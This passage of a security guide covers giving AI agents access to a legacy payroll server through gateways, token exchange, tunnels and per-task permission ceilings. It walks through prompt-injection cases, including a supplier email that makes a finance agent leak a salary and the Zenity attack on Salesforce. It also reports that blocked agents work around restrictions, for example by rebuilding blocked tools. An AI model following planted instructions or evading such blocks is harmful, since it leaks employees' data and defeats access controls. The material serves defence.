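A reviewer who can't tell whether a system authenticates its callers or trusts network location should refuse it, because a wrong refusal is more likely to be noticed than a wrong acceptance. An employee who needs the refused system will probably complain within days. But if the company accepts a system that trusts network location, the agent will work smoothly and perhaps nobody will notice the mistake.

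Approving a whole machine after testing only one of its services is a likely mistake. The expenses system may require a sign-in on its main port while a forgotten debugging page on another port responds to anyone. The register should therefore list each port separately. Palantir's proxy similarly limits connections to the host and port configured for each source.

Another mistake is to rely on a system's description of itself. In Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to external MCP*, the gateway checks a previously registered specification to see whether a tool is read-only. If the specification wrongly labels a tool as read-only, a rule that allows only read-only tools will let that tool change data. Surapani and colleagues argue that an inventory should rest on evidence of what each tool can do. They would tie each entry to a specific version of the tool and review it whenever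 the tool changes.

A correct entry can also become wrong. An administrator may turn off a login while looking for a fault and forget to turn it back on, or an update may add an operation that lacks a check. The company can repeat the first part of the test automatically every day, because it needs only one harmless request per operation. It can repeat the second part after every update. If either part fails, the permission system should suspend the grants and close open connections. Even with a daily test, a disabled login could go unnoticed for up to 24 hours.

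Changes to an agent matter just as much, because they can break the boundary conditions even when the destination stays the same. The permission system should recalculate those conditions whenever an agent gains a new source of text, a new group of users or a new place to send its output. AWS recommends continually checking that network settings still match the intended design and raising an alarm when a change opens an unauthorised path. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends comparing the list of registered agents with those running, which could reveal agents that nobody reviewed.

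Routine maintenance can weaken the rule. In Google's design, an agent gets a new identifier each time somebody redeploys it, so it loses its old grants and the gateway refuses its calls. That failure is safe, but the tutorial also includes a command to run after every redeployment that gives the agent access to all registered MCP servers. An administrator who used it to save time would discard every earlier decision about which servers the agent needed.

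### The cost of the inventory

This rule protects a company's legacy systems even if the company hasn't found them all. The permission system denies agents access to a forgotten server because nobody registered it. If the company has 400 internal systems and its agents need 25, it has to test and maintain entries only for those 25. With a list of forbidden systems, it would have to find and examine all 400, and agents could reach any server it missed.

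The restrictions hinder the agents' work instead. In the study by Davidovich and colleagues, restrictions reduced the success rate of all 12 combinations of model and harness by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and raised the average cost per task by 16% to 167%. Those restrictions also covered files and administrative privileges, so the figures overstate the effect of network rules alone. The limited list of websites by itself made only one of the 89 tasks impossible.

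The agents seldom gave up. In the two tasks the researchers examined most closely, nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as rebuilding a blocked tool from its source code. At the payroll company, an agent that can't reach the payroll server might look for salaries in an old spreadsheet on a shared drive. Unlike blocking the payroll server alone, denying everything unregistered gives some protection against this.

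To find out what agents need, the company can run the rule for a few weeks in a mode that only records what it would have denied. Both *Avalon-M1* and Google's tutorial describe such a mode. It provides no protection. In the tutorial, the agent sends an email that the policy is meant to forbid, and the policy blocks such emails only after it is switched to enforcement. The company should therefore block any system it already knows to be location-only on the first day, and use the recording mode only where it can accept continued access for a while.

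It should also try a fixed set of ordinary tasks before enforcing a new rule. Joshi describes a change to his harness that hid files containing credentials. The change passed a security review that measured only what it blocked, but a later check showed that it had also stopped some projects from reading their own settings.

After enforcement begins, the company can use the log to see where the rule blocks the most work. If finance staff ask the agent for payroll data 50 times a week, the company can weigh that demand against the cost of a gateway that would authenticate them.

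## What can be done when the work needs the legacy system?

Some work needs payroll data. A finance officer may want an agent to check the month's overtime against the rota before payday, but the rule against location-only systems blocks her as well as the warehouse supervisor. To give an agent access to the data, the company can put an authenticating gateway in front of the payroll server, copy selected data to a store that authenticates callers, let only the server's own users use the agent, or replace the server.

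A gateway is usually the best choice if the company can't alter the old server and the agent needs current data or has to change records.

### An authenticating gateway

The gateway carries out the checks that the payroll server can't. Suppose the company runs one at 10.20.8.20, and the supervisor asks the staff agent for her September payslip:

1. The harness calls an operation named "read own payslip". It sends the month and a token that identifies the supervisor and the agent.
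2. The gateway checks that the company's sign-on service issued the token, that the token is for this gateway and that it is still valid.
3. The gateway finds the operation on its list and checks that both the supervisor and the agent may use it.
4. It looks up the employee number of the person named in the token and writes a new request to the payroll server.
5. The payroll server returns the record because the request comes from 10.20.8.20.
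6. The gateway removes any fields that the operation doesn't cover, logs the user, agent and operation, and returns the rest.

The model never writes the request that reaches the payroll server. It can only choose from a short list of operations:

| Operation | Who may use it | Whose record it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Read own payslip | All 3,000 employees, through either agent | The person named in the token |
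| Read a salary record | 40 finance staff, through the finance agent | Any employee named in the request |
| Propose new bank details | 40 finance staff, through the finance agent | Any employee, once a second finance officer approves the change outside the agent |

The supervisor cannot look up a colleague's pay, because "read own payslip" has no field for a colleague's name and the gateway blocks her from using the other two operations. An operation such as "run this database query" would remove this protection, because anyone allowed to use it could read every record.

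The July 2026 version of MCP lets a gateway route traffic by a header containing the method, without inspecting the whole message, according to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But the payroll gateway still has to read the message to find out which record it concerns.

### Closing the other routes

The gateway protects payroll only if the payroll server rejects all other connections. *Protected IP protected application reference architecture*, by Okta, which sells sign-on software, describes a web application that accepts connections only from selected machines, such as the gateway. Firewalls block connections from outside the network, and routing and address rules block unauthorised ones from inside. Okta says the drawbacks are that this design needs more than one firewall, a second DNS server and the address rules.

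The payroll company would replace the range 10.20.0.0/16 with the single address 10.20.8.20. Finance staff would then also sign in and open the payroll pages through the gateway. If the company kept the old range, the staff agent at 10.20.6.30 could still contact the payroll server directly and bypass the gateway's checks.

An agent in a rented cloud environment may also have such a route. Google Cloud explains that traffic from agents on its hosting service appears to come from an address in the customer's network. The traffic can then reach any destination the network can route to, which may include machines in the customer's offices. Google Cloud recommends firewall policies to limit which destinations the traffic can reach.

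Before narrowing the range, the company should record which machines contact the payroll server. A month of records may not be enough, because a program that prepares tax statements might run only once a year. Each legitimate program needs either its own identity at the gateway or a temporary exception. An agent running on a machine with an exception can bypass the gateway.

Some payroll software runs on staff computers and uses a protocol that the gateway can't interpret. In that case, the company may have to let the 40 finance computers keep direct access to the payroll system. The staff agent still couldn't reach the system directly, but a personal agent on a finance officer's computer could.

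A firewall also checks only the traffic that passes through it, and two machines on the same local network may exchange messages that bypass it. The company should therefore put the payroll server on a small network shared only with the gateway. This makes it harder for another machine to pose as 10.20.8.20. Bellovin's 1989 exception applies to a fully secured network, which is far more realistic with two machines than with a whole office.

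### How the user's identity reaches the gateway

The gateway needs proof of who the supervisor is. OAuth is a standard way for a person to let a program use a service on their behalf without giving the program a password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, describes how an agent's software obtains this permission from an MCP server's users. If the payroll gateway is an MCP server, the main steps are:

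1. The harness contacts the gateway without a token. The gateway refuses, and its reply leads the harness to the sign-on service and can state the permissions it needs.
2. The harness sends the supervisor's browser to the sign-on service and names the gateway as the intended recipient of the token.
3. The supervisor signs in and approves the request. Her browser carries a temporary code back to the harness.
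4. The harness exchanges the code for an access token. It must also present a secret that it created beforehand, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.
5. The harness attaches the token to every request, and the gateway checks that the token was meant for it.

The supervisor's password never enters the model's input. The harness should keep the token out of the input too, because text from a supplier could cause the model to repeat it in a reply.

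MCP makes authorization optional, so a server can follow the specification without requiring anyone to sign in. Under the specification, MCP servers that run as local processes should take credentials from their environment instead of using the authorization procedure, so every caller may share one set of credentials.

An MCP extension for enterprises lets a company avoid a separate sign-in for each server. The employee signs in to the company's identity provider as usual. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the provider signs a short-lived statement that the user may reach a specific MCP server through a specific program. The program exchanges the statement for an access token without opening a browser. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that products such as Claude, Cursor and VS Code are moving towards direct support, but warns that building support into every internal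 tool would be costly and fragile.

### When another server stands in between

Suppose the staff agent connects to an HR server, an MCP server that offers tools for payslips, holidays and expenses. The supervisor's token is for the HR server, but that server has to call the payroll gateway to get her payslip. The simplest method would be to forward her token to the gateway.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids a server from forwarding a token it receives to another service. Its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to accept only tokens issued for it and to use a separate token when it calls another service. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons. A forwarded token can bypass controls that depend on its intended recipient, and the next service may wrongly assume that somebody has already checked the token. The logs can also attribute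 the request to the wrong source. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who takes over one service can use the token at the others.

Forwarding the user's own token is tempting because it tells the existing service who the user is, so the service can apply the rules it already has. *Token passthrough violates MCP specification* gives this reason. It is an issue report for rmcp-openapi-server, an open-source program that turns existing web services into agent tools. Apollo GraphQL, a software company, also notes that many business systems rely on the original token to separate one user's data from another's.

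Token exchange preserves the user's identity without forwarding the user's token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the standard. The HR server sends the sign-on service the supervisor's token, proof of its own identity and the name of the payroll gateway. If the company's policy allows the request, the sign-on service returns a new token meant only for the gateway. In the standard's example, the new token lasts one minute.

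The contents of the payroll token might look like this:

```
{
  "aud":   "https://payroll-gateway.internal",
  "sub":   "supervisor-208",
  "scope": "payslip.read-own",
  "exp":   1791366196,
  "act": {
    "sub": "hr-server",
    "act": { "sub": "staff-agent" }
  }
}
```

The "aud" field identifies the intended recipient, "sub" identifies the user, "scope" specifies the permitted operation, and "exp" gives the expiry time. The "act" field identifies the program acting for the user, with earlier programs nested inside it.

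The nesting limits the gateway's access decisions. Jones and colleagues require the recipient to base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, which here is the HR server. The gateway may log the staff agent's name, but may not use it to give that agent fewer rights than the finance agent. The company has to apply that distinction in the sign-on service, before the service issues the token, or connect each agent directly to the gateway.

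If the HR server sends the supervisor's token without proof of its own identity as the actor, the standard calls the result impersonation. The new token names only the supervisor, so the gateway can't distinguish the request from one she sent herself. Even if the server sends both proofs, the sign-on service decides whether the new token names both parties. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that existing standards lack a consistent way to record the agent alongside the user. The document is an individual proposal, so a company should inspect the tokens its own sign-on service produces before it writes rules that depend on the agent's name.

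Cancelling the supervisor's original token doesn't automatically cancel the new one, because the standard treats an exchange as a single event that creates no lasting link between the two tokens. Having the new token expire after a minute limits the damage.

Token exchange can pass the supervisor's identity only as far as the gateway. The payroll server doesn't accept tokens, so the gateway's request to it doesn't identify any user, and the gateway must finish every check before sending that request.

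### How the gateway can become a confused deputy

The payroll server still relies on network location, but now trusts one address instead of 65,536. The gateway is a potential confused deputy because it can obtain any employee's record, while the supervisor may see only her own. A mistake in the gateway's code could give her access to every record.

The "read own payslip" operation might take the employee number from the tool call instead of the token, and then the model could supply a colleague's number. Or the gateway might insert the month into a database query without checking it, so a caller could add text that changes the query. The gateway should accept a month only in a fixed form, such as 2026-09.

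Other software on the gateway's machine creates the same risk. For example, an SSRF flaw in a monitoring tool there would let an attacker reach the payroll server. The machine should run no software other than the gateway, especially not an agent.

Limiting each user's requests reduces the harm from some mistakes. With a limit of 20 payslips a day, a supervisor who found a way to read other people's payslips would need 150 days to collect all 3,000. The limit would not stop an attacker who took over the gateway's machine, because that attacker could contact the payroll server without using the gateway's software.

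The gateway is also a single point of failure, and an outage on payday would block finance staff as well as agents. A second gateway would reduce that risk, but the payroll server would then have to trust another address.

Even so, the gateway is a clear improvement. The company can read and test the gateway's code, and it can fix a fault in one operation without changing the payroll server.

### Tunnels for cloud-hosted agents

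An agent such as Claude or ChatGPT may run on its provider's computers and have no address on the company's network. Anthropic and OpenAI offer tunnels that connect such an agent to a private MCP server. Software inside the company's network opens an outgoing connection, and the agent's requests arrive through it, so the firewall can keep blocking incoming connections.

According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic presents its tunnels as a way to give agents access to internal databases and other services while keeping existing security boundaries. The firewall boundary stays in place, but the tunnel may still break the payroll server's intended boundary, because people who previously couldn't reach the server can now send it requests through the tunnel.

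Suppose the company puts a payroll MCP server at 10.20.8.40 behind Anthropic's tunnel. Based on Anthropic's description, a request would travel as follows:

1. A connector inside the company's network opens a connection to Cloudflare, the network provider that Anthropic uses, and keeps it open.
2. The supervisor asks Claude about pay. Claude sends an MCP request through that connection to a proxy inside the company's network.
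3. The proxy decrypts the request, checks that the destination is in an allowed range of private addresses and forwards it to the MCP server.
4. The MCP server queries the payroll server, and the answer returns along the same path.

Anthropic's *MCP tunnels* lists three layers of protection. One keeps unauthorised programs out of the tunnel, another prevents Cloudflare from reading the requests, and the third is OAuth on each MCP server, which the customer has to set up. The tunnel itself "does not authenticate" to the MCP server, so Anthropic's guide for administrators says that every server behind a tunnel should still require OAuth. Each member then has to sign in with their own account before Claude can call that server's tools.

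Anthropic promises to send Claude's requests only to tunnels that belong to the customer's own organisation. If the payroll MCP server doesn't use OAuth, Claude users outside the company therefore couldn't reach it, but thousands of the company's own employees might be able to.

OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* describes a similar arrangement. A program called tunnel-client runs inside the network, repeatedly checks OpenAI for waiting requests, forwards them to the MCP server and returns the answers. The company links each tunnel to the OpenAI organisations and ChatGPT workspaces that may use it. Sign-in to the MCP server is a separate setting. OpenAI's guide explains how OAuth can work through the tunnel but, unlike Anthropic's guidance, does not say that every private server should require it.

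According to the guide, tunnel-client can also start an MCP server as a local process. Under MCP, such servers are supposed to take credentials from their environment, so a company that chooses this option should check how the server will distinguish between users.

OpenAI's tunnel can reach ordinary web services as well as MCP servers, through a component called Harpoon. Kurylenko (2026) explains in *Making private MCP servers reachable without making them public* that the customer registers a list of targets and permitted methods, and an agent can call only those targets. Harpoon also limits the size of replies, the time allowed and the handling of redirects. According to OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel client* (2026), it accepts no calls until the customer has registered a target.

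These restrictions resemble the gateway's named operations, but they limit what an agent may request, not which payroll records each employee may see. Kurylenko explains that the web request still starts inside the customer's network. The payroll server would answer it if the company registered that server as a target and tunnel-client ran at an accepted address. The company should register the gateway instead, and the gateway should require proof of each user's identity.

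Now suppose the company follows Anthropic's advice and requires employees to sign in to the payroll MCP server. The payroll server behind it still trusts network location, so the result depends on what the MCP server does with the supervisor's identity:

| What the payroll MCP server does | Result when the supervisor asks for a colleague's salary |
|---|---|
| Requires no sign-in | She gets the salary, and the MCP server can't record who asked |
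| Requires sign-in, then runs any query | She gets the salary, and the log contains her name |
| Requires sign-in and checks her rights for each operation | The MCP server refuses |

An MCP server that rejects requests without a token but runs any query after sign-in would pass the first part of the two-part test and fail the second.

To refuse the supervisor's requests, the MCP server has to make all the checks described for the gateway, and the payroll server has to reject requests from every machine except the MCP server. The MCP server is then the gateway, and the tunnel only carries requests to it.

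The tunnel software needs its own limits. By default, Anthropic's proxy can connect to addresses in all three standard private ranges. The 10.0.0.0/8 range alone covers more than 16 million addresses, including the payroll server's. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels security* recommends allowing the smallest ranges that cover the MCP servers and using firewall rules to limit what the tunnel's programs can reach. The payroll company can restrict the proxy to 10.20.8.40.

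Anthropic's tunnels are still a research preview, and the company may change or withdraw them at any time, so a business should not depend on one to run payroll.

### A copy of selected data

Some tasks need only part of the payroll data, and yesterday's figures may be good enough. The company can then copy that part to a separate store and keep all agents away from the payroll server:

1. The payroll manager lists the fields that the agent's tasks require, such as overtime hours and monthly pay, and leaves out bank details.
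2. Every night, an export program reads those fields from the payroll server and sends them to the store.
3. The store requires a token with each request. It lets finance staff read every row and other employees only their own.
4. The permission system allows agents to use the store and continues to deny them the payroll server.

An agent can't reveal a bank account number that the store doesn't contain, however someone words the request, and it can't change anyone's pay. The export program still contacts the payroll server from a trusted address, but it runs a fixed query and reads no messages, so outsiders have little chance to steer it. The program should send data to the store, which needs no route back.

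The copy can be up to a day out of date, and the agent can't use it to correct a record. It is also a second place from which the data can be stolen. The company has to secure the copy's backups, delete its records on the same schedule as the original, and remove people's access when they leave the finance department.

Totals can also reveal individual salaries. If the supervisor is on a two-person team and can see its combined pay, she can subtract her own salary to find her colleague's. Hiding totals for small teams helps, but comparing two nightly copies could still reveal the pay of someone who joined a larger team in between. The store should leave out any total that the task doesn't need.

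### An agent for finance staff only

The company could instead give the finance department an agent that contacts the payroll server directly. This would require an exception in the permission system, which normally denies all agents access to systems that rely only on network location. The exception should name one agent and one server, have an expiry date, and apply only while both boundary conditions hold.

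The company would set up this agent as follows:

1. It gives the agent a separate machine and narrows the payroll server's rule to that machine and the 40 finance computers.
2. It lets only the 40 finance staff sign in.
3. It removes every tool that reads email, web pages or documents from outside the department.
4. It returns answers only to the person who asked, and blocks messages to shared channels.
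5. It prevents other agents and programs from calling this one.

With a cloud-hosted agent, the tunnel settings can help restrict access. OpenAI lets a company link a tunnel to a particular ChatGPT workspace, so finance could have its own. Linking the tunnel to a workspace that all 3,000 employees use would give too many people access unless other controls limited the agent to finance staff.

This arrangement keeps the supervisor out without a gateway or any change to the payroll software. But anyone on the finance staff can still get any record through the agent.

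The input condition is also hard to maintain. A finance officer may paste a supplier's email into the chat. The payroll records may also contain text from outside the department, such as the reason an employee gave for an overtime claim. If an employee writes an instruction in that field, the agent will read it when it opens the record. To maintain the condition, the company would have to remove all such fields before the text reached the model.

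Read-only access would limit what a planted instruction could make the agent do, but only the harness could enforce it, and only for calls it can inspect. The finance-only agent is therefore a reasonable temporary measure for a small group with simple records, but a poor permanent substitute for a gateway.

### Replacing the payroll server

A new payroll system could identify both the user and the agent, and apply the user's rights itself. The company would move to it in stages:

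1. It lists every person and program that uses the old server.
2. It sets up the new system with an identity for each of them and tests what each can do.
3. It runs both systems for several paydays and compares the results.
4. It moves the old records to an archive that authenticates callers, then switches the old server off.

After the move, the supervisor gets the same answer whether she asks through an agent, a browser or another program, because the payroll system itself checks her permissions. The company no longer has to keep a separate gateway's rules consistent with the actual access rules.

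Replacement takes the longest and costs the most. While both systems run, the old one is as exposed as before, so the company still has to block agents from it. Some companies keep the old server running for years in case an auditor asks for a record. If that server stays on the network and still trusts network location, the replacement has not removed the risk.

A new system can also trust network location, so it must pass the same two-part test as any other destination before an agent may use it.

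### Who can reach payroll under each arrangement?

| Arrangement | Whose requests the old payroll server accepts | What the supervisor can get through an agent | What finance staff can do through an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | Any machine in 10.20.0.0/16, including the staff agent's | Any record | Read or change any record |
| Gateway | The gateway | Her own payslip | Use the operations the gateway permits |
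| Copy of selected data | 40 finance computers and the export program's machine | Her own rows in the copy | Read the copied fields, but change nothing |
| Finance-only agent | 40 finance computers and the finance agent's machine | Nothing | Read any record, and change records if the harness permits |
| Replacement | Nobody's, once it is switched off | Whatever her own rights allow in the new system | Whatever their own rights allow in the new system |

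The table assumes that the company closes every other route and that the new checks work.

The company can use different arrangements for different tasks. If most of the finance department's questions concern last month's overtime, an agent could answer them from a nightly copy, with much less risk than live access. The few tasks that change bank details could go through a gateway that requires a second person's approval. If the company plans to replace the payroll server next year, it may be cheaper to keep agents out until then and let finance staff look up the remaining records themselves.

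## Does authenticating each caller solve the problem?

No. Authentication closes the gap that the payroll server left open, but a valid identity proves only whose rights a request uses, not who wanted the request made or where the answer will go.

Suppose the company has built the gateway and, because every request now carries a user's identity, lets the finance agent read and answer email from suppliers. A finance officer asks the agent to deal with the morning's messages, one of which contains an instruction to look up the managing director's salary and include it in the reply. If the model complies, it calls "read a salary record" and the harness attaches the officer's token. All the gateway's checks succeed because the officer is allowed to use this operation through this agent. The gateway returns the salary, and the agent emails it to the supplier.

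The permission system would approve the call too. It tests the two boundary conditions only for destinations that don't receive the user's identity.

### Misuse of valid authority

Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a way for untrusted text to take effect with the user's authority. They separate the record of who gave authority to whom from the record of where information came from and where it can go. The officer's token belongs to the first record. The gateway never receives the part of the second record that shows a supplier wrote the instruction.

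Authentication still limits the damage. If the same text reached the staff agent while it was working for the warehouse supervisor, the gateway would return only her own payslip. A steered agent can fetch other people's records only when it is working for one of the 40 finance staff.

An attacker may also alter an action the user requested. *MetaPI* (2026) distinguishes adding an action, such as sending out a password, from redirecting one the agent would have taken anyway, such as changing the recipient of a payment. Redirection is harder to spot because the type of action matches the task. If an officer asks the agent to propose new bank details, planted text could replace the account number. The second officer's approval helps only if that officer compares the number with the employee's original request.

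Sometimes an authenticated user tries to manipulate the agent. Siu and colleagues give the example of a customer who tells a service agent to ignore its instructions and explain the company's confidential pricing algorithm. Authenticating the customer doesn't prevent this, although it helps an investigator afterwards.

Researchers have shown that correctly configured agents can misuse their access. Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* (2025) describes tests of an agent that could search both the web and a company's files. Hidden text on a web page contained instructions to find an internal secret and send it to an outside server. The researchers made 1,068 attempts on each model. Some models consistently followed the instructions and others almost never did, and model size did not reliably predict which.

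The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes another demonstration, in which the security firm Zenity planted instructions in customer records stored in Salesforce. A routine question from a sales representative then led Salesforce's assistant to replace customers' email addresses. Salesforce fixed the flaw in July 2025.

Data can also reach the wrong people when an employee acts on an agent's advice. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, a Meta employee followed an agent's answer to a technical question, and engineers without clearance could then see sensitive data for more than two hours. Meta confirmed the incident but said "no user data was mishandled". Checking the agent's access might not have prevented this, because the employee who acted on the advice had valid rights.

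Authentication is still necessary. Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, reports that 92% of companies with an AI-related incident had inadequate controls on access to their AI systems. The article gives no rate for companies without an incident, so the figure doesn't show how much adequate controls would have helped.

### Google's Beyond Zero

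Two proposals from 2026 try to limit what an agent can do with valid authority. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes Google's successor to BeyondCorp. BeyondCorp decided whether a user and device could open an application, while Beyond Zero decides whether to allow each action on each resource, such as reading one document. It treats people and agents alike.

Fixed rules set a minimum level of security, the paper's "floor". Above that floor, an AI reasoning engine assesses who is asking, how sensitive the data is and what the person is supposed to be working on. It can allow the action, deny it or issue a challenge, a request for more evidence such as a written reason, a touch on a security key or a manager's approval. The system can also impose a containment, which withdraws some or all of a user's access.

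An AI model is too slow to work all this out during each request, so the system prepares most of it beforehand. It reads personnel and project records, labels documents by sensitivity and notes which customers each employee is working for. A slower analysis can later find patterns, such as an employee opening six times as many files as colleagues in similar jobs.

The paper's main example is SalesGenie, an internal agent with permission to read sales reports:

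1. An employee who handles only financial-services accounts in the Northeast prompts SalesGenie. The agent tries to query a company-level strategy document in Google Drive.
2. Under BeyondCorp, the employee and the agent both have valid identities and permission to read sales reports, so the request succeeds.
3. Beyond Zero finds that the document has the highest confidentiality label. A policy requires a matching work assignment for such data, and the employee has none.
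4. The system issues two challenges. The employee must confirm that they intended the agent's request, and then get approval from the team that owns the document.
5. The employee fails the challenges. The slower analysis examines their other recent activity, and the system contains them, usually without human review.

Asking for confirmation could expose an agent that is acting on planted text. Requiring approval from the document's owners could stop an employee from getting data they have no right to see. A fixed policy determines when the system issues a challenge, but the policy relies on labels that AI helped to produce. If the system had labelled the strategy document as an ordinary sales report, the policy would not have applied.

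The finance officer's case is harder. Reading salaries is part of her job, so her role, her work and the data all match. To catch the supplier's instruction, the engine would have to detect that she had asked for help with email, not for a salary. Valente and Zalewski propose using records of an agent's prompts and plans to check whether its actions match what the user intended, but they report no measurements of how well this works.

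In *Going Beyond Zero*, Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) claim that Google's early internal deployments have improved its detection of access abuse. They give no figures and promise further papers. InfoQ's *Beyond Zero* (2026) quotes Kane Narraway, a security manager at Canva, who calls the paper "aspirational" and points out that Google hasn't built all the components.

InfoQ also reports the objection that access control should be deterministic, with the same request always getting the same answer. The fixed floor partly meets this objection because the engine can add challenges on top of rules the company can test. But Valente and Zalewski expect that mature versions could skip some security-key checks when the engine rates the risk as low, so a mistaken rating would remove a protection. A company could avoid that by letting the engine add restrictions but never lift them.

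### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, published by the network company Cloudflare, proposes giving each agent so few capabilities that there is less to judge. His system authorises one task at a time. Someone first writes a template that lists the operations a type of task needs. When a task starts, the system calculates a ceiling:

ceiling = template ∩ user's rights ∩ agent's rights.

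The symbol ∩ means that only permissions found in every set are kept. The system then applies any further limits set by the data's owner. The agent can't raise its maximum permissions during the task, and its credential expires when the task ends. Using the credential also requires a key held by the harness, so a thief can't use a copied credential alone.

Silverlock's Trust Ratchet can lower the limit on an agent's permissions during a task. When the agent reads protected data, the system removes capabilities specified in advance in the policy, and the agent can regain them only in a newly authorised task.

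In his example, an agent compares a payment processor's nightly report with two company ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. It can also open a support case with the processor if something goes wrong. Reading the report triggers the ratchet:

| Capability | Before the agent receives the report | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the processor's report | Yes | No |
| Read the two ledgers | Yes | Yes |
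| Open a support case with the processor | Yes | No |
| Post a fixed-format summary to the finance channel | Yes | Yes |

The harness fetches the report but withholds it from the model while the system removes the two capabilities and closes any connections that depend on them. The report stays blocked until every component that enforces the policy confirms the change.

The agent then reads the ledgers. One contains a note with an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case, and the agent tries to do so. The harness rejects the call, and the network separately blocks a direct connection to the processor.

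The summary could also leak data, so its format allows only a status and numerical totals, with no free text. A separate program stores the result and gives the agent an identifier, and the agent can submit only that identifier for posting. The program that posts the result always sends it to the same finance channel.

This would stop the attack in the supplier's email at the payroll company, because the finance agent would lose the ability to send email before it received any salary figures. An officer who had a legitimate reason to send payroll figures to an outside accountant would need a separate task with its own approval.

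The ratchet is mainly a defence against leaks. It wouldn't stop the note in the ledger from persuading the agent to report that the accounts matched when they didn't, because the agent would need none of the removed capabilities to do so. Silverlock acknowledges that data could still escape through a compromised destination, an output format that allows too much, or a route the system doesn't control.

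Silverlock leaves open what to do when one agent serves several people with different rights. If Alice may see revenue data and Bob may not, an agent in their shared channel could answer Bob using something it read for Alice. Limiting the agent to what both may see would prevent this but make it less useful to Alice. Silverlock cites CI-Work, a test of simulated office tasks that found privacy violations in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. He knows of no widely deployed system that solves the whole problem.

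### What each design assumes

| | Beyond Zero | Agent Access Model |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the decision | Fixed rules and an AI engine's judgement | Fixed rules for the task |
| What the company must know | Each person's work and each document's sensitivity | The operations each type of task needs and which data is protected |
| Most suitable work | Varied requests from people and agents | Repeated tasks that follow a pattern |
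| Likely mistake | The engine misreads an unusual request | The template permits too much or too little |
| Published results | None, only a claim of improvement without figures | None |

Silverlock considers the designs compatible, because a ceiling leaves a reasoning engine fewer actions to evaluate. He also warns that an attacker can use the same text to steer the agent and to influence how the engine interprets intent. A ceiling avoids that problem, but someone has to predict what the agent will need. That is easy for a nightly reconciliation and much harder for a chat agent that 3,000 employees can ask anything.

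With the old payroll server, either design would need the gateway to supply the identities and enforce the decisions. No one has yet published test results for either design.

### What a test of delegation found

Both designs need reliable evidence of which agent is acting and what authority it has received. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi examined whether common software provides this evidence. They assumed that an attacker controls everything the model writes, then asked whether the agent could still exceed its delegated authority.

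They considered three toolkits for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen), MCP's authorization rules, and a broker they had built themselves. The broker is a program that checks every tool call and issues a narrower credential each time one agent delegates to another:

| Threat | The three toolkits, by default | MCP's rules | The broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text turns an agent's authority to the attacker's purpose | Not prevented | Not prevented | Blocked |
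| An attacker reuses a stolen token elsewhere | Not prevented | Partly prevented | Blocked |
| Planted text leads an agent to exceed its task's permissions | Not prevented | Not prevented | Blocked |
| An attacker takes over a sub-agent with too much authority | Not prevented | Not prevented | Blocked |

Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification for MCP. None of the three toolkits claims to be an authorization system, so the findings show only what developers get if they add no authorization of their own.

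MCP did better on stolen tokens because it ties each token to one server. But it doesn't require an agent to narrow the authority it delegates to another agent. MCP's ratings for key rotation, withdrawing access and audit records differ between the paper's two tables, so they need checking against the specification.

The paper also checked nine standards and protocols against eight requirements, such as short-lived credentials and a traceable chain of authority, and found that no single one met them all.

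In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised sub-agent with a shared token could reach all 8,100 actions in the environment. With the broker, it could reach an average of 1.5 actions, the ones its task required. The broker also rejected 200,000 forged tokens, and each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second. One attack succeeded. An attacker could use a stolen token by also passing as the program that owned it, so the broker needs a reliable way to identify each program.

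The broker limits a hijacked agent to its delegated authority, but the agent can still misuse that authority. If the finance officer delegates both salary lookups and supplier email, the broker will approve the hijacked agent's requests for either one.

Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. The tests used a simplified environment without a live model, and the broker's code isn't public, so nobody outside the company can check it. Dantuluri and Sundi's finding about the toolkits is better supported than their broker results because Mellafe Zuvic independently reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph.

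Many organisations still don't authenticate each caller properly. Zhou and colleagues studied 7,973 MCP servers that were live on the internet and found that more than 40% offered tools without any authentication. They also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

### Blocked work and unapproved agents

Refusing agents access to location-only systems has a cost, because staff may respond as Clinton described and use agents that nobody monitors.

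Surveys suggest that unapproved AI use is common. Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* reports that 29% of employees have used unapproved agents for work, based on a 2025 survey of more than 1,700 data security professionals rather than employees in general. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* cites other Microsoft research in which 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) gives a figure of 27% for government professionals. The surveys cover different tools and groups, and they don't show how often people turned to unapproved AI because of a refusal.

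But refusal is a plausible reason. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre finds that staff often choose unapproved tools because the approved ones don't meet their needs or the policies are unclear or too restrictive. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes an employee who found another way to give an agent access to internal documents after the approved connection failed.

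Giving the approved agent direct access to the payroll server would be a poor solution because it would add a second risky route. A personal agent on a finance computer could still reach the server.

It is better to give staff an approved way to do the work, such as the nightly copy of overtime data, and to tell them when the gateway will be ready. Microsoft recommends offering secure alternatives and blocking unauthorised applications. The NCSC advises organisations to reduce unapproved use rather than try to eliminate it, because they can't block every AI tool, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*.

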